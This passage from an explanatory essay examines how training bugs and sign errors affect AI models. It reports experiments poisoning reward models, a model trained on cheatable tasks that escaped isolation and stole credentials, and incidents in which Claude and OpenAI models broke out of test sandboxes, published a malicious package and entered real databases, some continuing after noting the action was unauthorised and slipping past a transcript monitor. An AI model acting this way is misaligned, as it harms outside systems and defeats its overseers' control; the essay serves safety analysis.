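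An October 2026 experiment on reward models comes closest to an ordinary bug. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a reward model that its developers had trained on 26 million comparisons and trained it on 1,000 more about medicine, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. A script that swapped the preferred and rejected answers would produce the same records. Before this training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in none of 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 86% of the pairs from seven other subjects, including law, sport and home repairs. When the 1,000 reversed comparisons were about finance instead, the figure was 97%.

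As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. This copy preferred harmful advice in just under 10% of the pairs, so most of the reversal came from the harmful labels rather than the extra training itself. The model trained on the harmful labels remained competent. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell from 83.8 to 78.5, still slightly above an unaltered rival's. Its score on the safety questions fell by 11 points, which an attentive developer might have noticed.

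A real labelling bug would probably do less harm. The reversed comparisons came last in training, with no correct ones among them, whereas a faulty script might reverse 1,000 records scattered through millions. The reversal also weakened the reward model's preferences. Before the medical training, it scored sound answers about 37 points higher than harmful ones on average; afterwards, it scored harmful ones only about 3 points higher. Those scores would therefore have a weaker effect on a policy trained on them, unless the developers rescaled them as OpenAI did in 2019. The preference for harmful answers also spread less to broad questions, such as what the model itself would wish for, where it reached 17% overall.

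*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes an experiment using flaws that had already occurred in real training. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model had never attacked anything without permission in simulated security tests. After the training, it broke out of its simulated isolation, stole credentials and, to get an answer key, attacked another organisation's systems, which it had described as real. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. When there was no obvious grader, it behaved well, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself.

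The researchers in all these experiments deliberately chose the bad data or flawed tasks, usually in a purer form than an accident would produce. None of the accidental training bugs described earlier is known to have spread this way.

### How Claude came to attack real computers

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability with exercises in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. A partner company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the machines connected. Nobody noticed until Anthropic searched its records in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

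The case that most concerns Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. The exercise included a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI and wait for the company to install it. It reached the internet by its 30th action and took more than 1,000 further actions trying to open an account. It looked for a phone number, tried to find money to pay for one, and eventually found an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's live database.

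The open connection was only part of the set-up error. The prompt gave Claude false information about its surroundings and didn't say which systems were off limits, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

Anthropic changed its mind in September after experiments on the records. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same responses from the outside systems, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The copies could recognise the real internet, so ignorance doesn't explain the original model's conclusion.

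Anthropic also edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, then let the model continue from there. When the edited record contained stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, about as often as before. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of trials.

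At the same decision points, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written, so they might have acted differently if they had started the exercise themselves. Still, the comparison suggests that both the set-up error and the model contributed to the attack. Without the error, Claude would have had no outside systems to attack, but a different model would probably have stopped earlier even with the same error.

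A model much weaker than Mythos 5 would presumably have given up on opening an account, so greater ability increased the damage that the open connection could cause. But more capable models don't always behave worse. Anthropic tested eight models in simulations of exercises with no permitted solution and of other tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing its isolation:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its isolation |
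|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which in these tests was true. Even so, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the more capable Mythos 5.1.

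Faulty training tasks may have contributed to Mythos 5's conduct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or program was only simulated. In some of these episodes, the task was broken and the intended solution was unavailable, and the model tried to finish by making up data or guessing passwords. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, and the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the broken tasks can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also left some exercises that teach a model to accept failure out of the final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It considers this a mistake, but the choice was deliberate, so it wasn't a bug.

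### When the fault is in the safety test

A measurement error does more harm when more depends on the measurement. Suppose a company adds strong safeguards to any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A new model can solve 60%, but a conversion fault like the one in the Apertus 1.5 tests makes the tested copy score 40%, so the company releases the model with weaker safeguards. If the model could solve only 6% of the tasks, the same fault might lower the score to 4%, and the company's decision would not change.

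Redwood Research worries most about errors of this kind, because developers plan to use such measurements to decide how fast to proceed and when to pause. If staged temptations intended for testing get into the training data, a model may learn to recognise tests. If developers select against the cheating they can see, they may end up with a model whose cheating is harder to see. In both cases the scores improve while developers know less about how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the accidental scoring of reasoning to several misconfigurations. This scoring similarly makes a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence.

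Anthropic counted three internet incidents in July, but the AI agents it used for the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

A safeguard can also be missing without anyone knowing. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap and revised an earlier risk assessment for the worse when it disclosed the problem. The same gap would hardly have mattered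 in a model that knew little biology, but the harm it could do grew as Anthropic's models became more knowledgeable.

### AI-written code in the pipeline

Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, as it describes in *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day, on average, as in 2024. More than 80% of the code going into production came from Claude. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that some people already find human review a bottleneck.

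A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If new code contains as many bugs per line as old code, and human reviewers catch the same share of them, eight times as much code leaves

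$$8 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 5.3$$

times as many bugs per engineer as before. To keep the number constant, the AI reviewer would have to catch seven-eighths of the bugs that people miss. But Claude may make fewer mistakes per line than an engineer, and much of the extra code may be in places where a bug does little damage. Human reviewers could also become less thorough as they get more to read, which would make the result worse.

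By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automatic system flagged, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Anthropic doesn't blame AI-written code for the backlog, but faster coding would create the same kind of backlog elsewhere.

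Redwood thinks AI workers are especially likely to miss errors such as exposed reasoning, because training mainly teaches them to do well on things that somebody might check. A model with bad aims might leave such an error on purpose, which would be sabotage rather than a bug. Redwood concludes that the period when execution failures are "mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic" is ending, and that Anthropic should improve its processes while its mistakes still damage only its reputation.

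### Reasons to expect less danger

Most bugs make a model worse at everything, including anything dangerous. The bug that made ChatGPT write nonsense in 2024 would have garbled instructions for a cyberattack as much as a recipe. The fault that limited Gemma 3's attention to recent text made the model bad at adding up a restaurant bill, and presumably at planning a long intrusion too. A bug of this kind can do more harm in a more capable model by disrupting more valuable work, but not by making the model a more capable attacker.

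Developers also watch their strongest models more closely. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its external security tests and introduced a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the machines are isolated. A company wouldn't take these precautions for a model that can only write short stories, so the chance of catching a fault may rise along with the damage it could do.

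AI reviewers can also catch bugs that people miss. Claude would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs, and those bugs had got past some of Anthropic's best engineers, according to HotHardware. AI reviewers are also improving. Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning, while Opus 4.6 missed it. If AI finds bugs faster than it writes them, pipelines could become safer even as they grow.

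The record so far is also fairly reassuring, since no known pipeline bug has caused a catastrophe. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security vendors who were checking new packages in isolated environments. The largest impact Anthropic identified in July came from Opus 4.7, which got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. Such access would ordinarily be treated as a crime, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

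In the most alarming incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their isolation during internal security tests and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Some sceptics doubt that even this involved a new kind of danger. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that such systems exist to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". If Newport is right, companies need better isolation more than a theory of misaligned AI.

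Newport is right that carelessness made the harm possible, but some of the agents had written that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and they carried on. When engineers design a test, a model that knowingly exceeds its task is harder to plan for than one that just does it. The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 30 serious bugs had each had a 9% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none. And most of the known bugs affected models that couldn't have carried out a major attack.

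### Can a bug change a model's aims but not its abilities?

Much of the disagreement is about whether nearly every bug damages a model's abilities. If so, a more capable model has more protection against its own faults, because it becomes less competent when something breaks. That protection disappears if a bug can redirect the model without weakening it.

Whether the same bug would do more harm in a more capable model seems to depend on what the faulty code does. Errors in arithmetic, or in how software loads the weights, disturb the calculations that every task relies on. Errors in labels, rewards or the choice of training data can leave those calculations intact and change only which behaviour the training favours. For example, Puri and Prakash's reward model kept most of its benchmark score but came to prefer harmful advice. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes was as truthful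 as before on questions unrelated to the sea.

Accidents have also done this, in a milder form. OpenAI's 2019 model stayed fluent because the KL penalty kept working. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were capable enough to search an illegal market for nuclear material, and the missing dataset probably contributed to their willingness to do it. That bug seems to have removed a restraint without making the model less useful to a criminal.

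Bugs have changed how models behave, but there is no known accident in which a bug gave a capable model a lasting goal that it pursued across different tasks. Opus 4 was too obedient, which is different from having a harmful goal of its own. Even the model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained on flawed tasks pursued high scores only within the task at hand, and they found no attempts to sabotage research. A company would still have to worry about a model that breaks into other people's computers to raise its score, whether or not this counts as an aim.

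### Would the company notice before using the model itself?

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and they may never release it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was an internal one, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release it. A safety check done only before release would miss a model that is never released. In its August risk report, Anthropic describes the danger as a model using powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. A model that writes and reviews training code could have such access.

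Developers have caught some faults before release. In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. They returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. The missing dataset in Opus 4's training was also found before release, but by then Apollo Research had advised against using an early version internally.

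OpenAI's incident was worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model never intended for release. In late May, one team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. A later review found that the agents' cheating and unauthorised messages had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

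Ordinary safety tests might not have helped. Qi, Wright and colleagues found it very hard to detect their model's misalignment with normal tests of behaviour, although it took part in every simulated attack they based on recent incidents. The security tests are also hazardous, because they give an unreleased model tools and a target, and remove some of its safeguards to show what it can do. If a more capable model is tested more often, as the optimists expect, a set-up error therefore has more chances to do damage.

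Since then, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of its models as agents. On the known incidents, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and is meant mainly to detect sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in those incidents, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the same monitor flagged about half.

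## Could a sign error produce the worst outcome instead of mere failure?

A program with a wrong sign usually doesn't work. Some writers on AI worry that a very capable system could do something far worse. If it had an accurate description of what people value and pursued those things competently, reversing one sign might make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. The 2019 OpenAI model often comes up in this debate, although it only wrote short passages of explicit text.

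### The argument

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than human extinction. An artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would do worse by keeping people alive to torment them than by quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. Their claim isn't specifically about sign errors, which are only one way such suffering could come about.

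Let $V$ be a function that scores every possible future, with higher scores for futures that are better by human values. An AGI that maximises $V$ looks for the best future, but if a bug makes it maximise $-V$, it looks for the worst. Suppose a flourishing world scores 100, extinction 0 and permanent torment −1,000. An AGI with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, would probably end up near 0, because it would use the materials that people need regardless of how this affected them. The AGI with the reversed sign would aim for −1,000, and it could identify that future only because somebody had described human values to it accurately.

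In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls an attempt that falls just short of success a near miss, and a reversed sign is the extreme case. In a milder case, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects much less suffering in this case than with a reversed sign, because the AGI isn't trying to cause any.

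More alignment research, the work of making AI pursue what people want, could therefore raise the risk of a near miss. With no such research the risk is about zero, because nobody has pointed the AGI towards human values, and with perfect research it is also zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so a little more research could increase it. Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly worse overall, since an AGI that doesn't pursue human values might also simulate suffering creatures whenever that helped with some calculation.

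For a bug to cause the worst outcome, five things would have to be true:

1. The system contains an explicit representation of human values, precise enough to distinguish the worst futures from merely bad ones.
2. One error reverses it.
3. The system stays competent after the reversal.
4. Nobody notices in time.
5. The system has enough power to act on the reversed values.

### Is there a sign to reverse?

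In the argument, a finished AGI has $V$ stored in one place with a sign in front of it. Developers don't build today's chatbots that way. Whatever a chatbot has learned about good conduct is spread across billions of weights. Each weight has its own sign, but reversing one would alter only a single connection. Yudkowsky's example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory is therefore very unlikely to reverse a current model's conduct, and error-correcting memory repairs most such faults anyway.

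A reward model is closer to $V$, and the training program contains a sign that determines whether the policy seeks high scores or low ones, as the 2019 bug showed. But changing that sign has no effect once the weights are final. A service that kept training its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would remain exposed to sign errors, because an engineer could change whether a stored 1 means thumbs-up or thumbs-down and forget to update the training code.

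Even so, a reward model is a poor substitute for $V$. Labellers rarely compare answers that involve a choice between catastrophes, so the model's lowest scores need not correspond to the worst possible future. A chatbot trained on the negated scores could insult its users or give them dangerous advice, but it wouldn't be trying to bring that future about.

The text used to train language models contains a great deal of information about what people dread. A training error might conceivably cause a model to act on some of that information without flipping the sign of anything stored in the model. Models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, which shows that bad conduct can spread beyond the subject of the training. But giving bad answers on many subjects is very different from consistently seeking the worst outcome.

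Developers also steer models with written instructions, where a missing "not" can reverse the meaning, much as a sign error does in code. Tomasik gives a human example. In 2016, John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning that appeared to come from Google. An aide asked the campaign's computer staff about it, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A gibberish reply would have done no harm. A language model might recognise such a slip from the rest of its prompt, but a training program applies whatever sign the code contains.

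### Partly and wholly reversed labels

Errors in the comparisons that people make between answers could also reverse a reward. If a person would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and the stored record is swapped with probability $\varepsilon$, the formula in *When Human Preferences Flip* gives the probability that the data show A as the winner:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

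Swapping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records multiplies the preference's distance from an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$. Suppose 90% of people prefer A. If 10% of the records are swapped, the data show 82% for A, and if 40% are swapped, they show 58%. At 50%, the data show an even split whatever people prefer. The data favour B only when more than half the records are swapped, and the preference is completely reversed only when all of them are.

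In the paper's experiments, the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in up to 40% of comparisons. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, directly on comparisons from two collections, then measured how often it ranked the better answer higher. With a standard training method, accuracy fell from 68% with no added swaps to 52% at the highest swap rate for one collection, and from 99% to 59% for the other. Accuracy moved towards the 50% expected from guessing but did not fall below it. Across all the models and methods tested, only one result was below 50%, at 48%.

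The noise harmed the model's own writing more. On the second collection, when the labels were clean, an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those it gave before this training 87% of the time. With 10% of the labels swapped, this fell to 34%, although the model could still pick the better answer in 93.5% of pairs. On the first collection, the judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 50% of the time at every rate of swapping. A modest amount of noise can leave a model writing worse than before the training, but the model could still recognise good answers, which suggests that the noise damaged its writing without reversing its preferences.

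The overall share of swapped records can be misleading, because $\varepsilon$ may differ between kinds of record. If a script swaps every comparison about medicine and no others, perhaps only 2% of the dataset is wrong, but everything the model learns about medicine is backwards. The reward model that Puri and Prakash trained on 1,000 reversed medical comparisons gave higher scores to harmful answers on other subjects too. Human errors are usually scattered, while faulty code tends to treat all records of a kind alike, so a complete reversal is more likely to come from a bug.

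A complete reversal is hard to detect from the data alone, because the reversed records are as consistent with one another as the correct ones were, but a few trusted comparisons make it easy to spot. If a sound reward model agrees with people on 70% of pairs, for example, its reverse agrees on 30%. If staff then check 50 pairs by hand, the reversed model has only about a 1 in 400 chance of agreeing with them on at least half.

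### Would the system stay competent?

A reversed sign in pretraining would train the model to give each correct next token a low probability, so it would never learn to write a sentence. Many other signs in a training program have little to do with values. For example, some reinforcement learning software gives a model a bonus for trying new strategies, and a model penalized for this instead would probably just learn very little.

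A sign error leaves a model competent only if it occurs after the model has acquired its skills or doesn't affect whatever maintains them. If a reward has one part for completing tasks and another for good conduct, reversing the total would teach the model to fail at its tasks, but reversing only the conduct part would leave the task part still rewarding skill, much as the KL penalty kept OpenAI's 2019 model fluent. A developer who computes the two parts in separate programs could make this mistake, so competence surviving a reversal is one of the more plausible steps in the argument.

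### Would anyone notice in time?

A reversed reward gives the highest scores to the answers people would like least, so bad behaviour becomes more obvious as training goes on. The model gains no reward by seeming well behaved, unlike the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment, which got more reward by leaving its plans to cheat out of its reasoning. To hide a reversed aim, a model would have to understand that people would stop the training if they noticed the aim, and care about what happened afterwards. A model that began with few skills would misbehave openly long before it could plan that far ahead.

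This reassurance is weaker if the model is already capable when the error occurs. A code change late in training could reverse the reward of a model that understands tests and monitoring. Developers also have a financial reason to keep expensive chips running overnight, and OpenAI's researchers slept through their faulty run in 2019. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the mistake may reach the public without being tested. Even then, users would probably notice such bad behavior quickly, as they did when ChatGPT produced nonsense in 2024.

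A current model could do real damage before anyone stopped it. An AI agent trained with a reversed conduct reward might break into many systems in a few hours if it had the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and an open internet connection. But a fate worse than extinction would require the system to overpower everyone who tried to stop it and then stay in control, and no current model is known to be able to do that.

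### How unlikely is it?

The worst outcome is improbable because all five conditions must hold, but multiplying their separate probabilities can underestimate its likelihood. Three of the conditions are that the sign error occurs, nobody notices, and the system has enough access to act. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would hold in one project in 1,000. But if one project in ten were so rushed that each condition had a 50% chance there, and the other nine were careful enough to keep the overall rate for each condition at 10%, all three would hold in about one project in 80. One condition may also make another less likely, because a team able to describe human values precisely would presumably check a sign.

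Two participants in an online debate about the 2019 incident estimated the danger, but their figures are personal opinions and don't measure quite the same risk. One considered an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of its intended objective, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. This person avoided a lower figure mainly out of caution about very small probabilities. The other first put the chance of a catastrophe from such a bug at roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the objections.

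Some people think that even one in a million is too high when the outcome is this bad. The Reducing Suffering essay applies such reasoning to an AGI that opposes suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a fraction $s$ of the greatest possible amount of suffering, and that this AGI would remove all of it if it worked as intended. If a sign error has probability $q$ of making the AGI create the maximum instead, the expected suffering is $q$ with the AGI and $s$ without it, so the AGI makes things worse on average whenever $q$ is greater than $s$. Tomasik uses one in a million for $s$ only as an illustration, and calls the calculation simplistic. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who can research such problems, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AGI's goals.

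The result depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can measure. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat makes it seem rational to give in, however unlikely the threat is. If somebody chose a probability only because smaller ones felt uncomfortable, it is a weak reason to give up on alignment research, though it may justify a precaution that takes little effort.

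### Leaving the worst outcomes out of the objective

One precaution is to add a decoy term $W$ to the AGI's objective $V$, making it $V + W$, where $W$ treats some harmless event as the worst thing that could happen. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of the whole objective flips, the AGI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The decoy is useless if the bug reverses only $V$, because the AGI then seeks the worst future for people and still avoids the paper.

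Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason. An AGI able to design its own successor would see that the pieces of paper are a danger only because its objective singles them out, so it would leave $W$ out of the successor. Designers could instead choose an event that would happen anyway, but they would have to weight it carefully so that the AGI didn't neglect everything else to prevent it.

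Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has suggested a neater design. The AGI maximises $XU$, where $U$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how good the future is and $X$ is a trivial switch that the AGI can set to 1 or −1. It sets $X$ to 1 and makes $U$ as high as possible. If a bug makes it minimise $XU$ instead, it sets $X$ to −1 and still makes $U$ as high as possible. This protects against a reversed sign in front of the formula, but not against reversed labels in the data the AGI learned $U$ from.

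Yudkowsky's preferred safeguard is never to give an early AGI a complete description of human values, especially the part that identifies fates worse than death. The AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. People labelling examples for it would give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. In the example with scores of 100, 0 and −1,000, torment would score 0, the same as extinction. An AGI with its sign flipped might still kill everyone, but its objective would give it no reason to prefer torment to extinction.

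Yudkowsky accepts the remaining danger because any AGI powerful enough to save the world is only a small error away from one that destroys it. Far fewer possible AGIs would produce fates worse than death, so designers can try to stay far away from those designs. The same precaution would help against extortion, because anyone who wants to threaten an AGI that can identify the worst possible future could learn from it what to threaten.

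The drawback is that early systems couldn't have the goal of learning everything people value, since anything that identifies the best futures also identifies the worst. A system that worked correctly would also treat death and something worse as equally bad, so it would have no reason to choose death if those were the only options. Tomasik mentions a similar trade-off in an objective that counts happiness and ignores suffering. If the sign flipped, a system with this objective would seek a world without happiness rather than one full of torment, but with the right sign it might fill the universe with badly made minds and disregard their pain.

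The same trade-off appears in the invented numbers used earlier for OpenAI's 2019 model. If explicit text had scored −1, the same as sad text, instead of −4, the model trained on the reversed reward would have written 29 times as much sad text as explicit text. But with the correct sign, the model would have written explicit text about 400 times as often as it did with a score of −4.

Language models can't fully meet Yudkowsky's condition, because their training text already describes the worst things people can imagine. Developers could still avoid rewarding fine distinctions between catastrophes, but they have good reason to discourage the most serious harms more strongly than minor ones. Checking the reward's sign on 50 trusted comparisons takes much less effort and lets them keep that difference.
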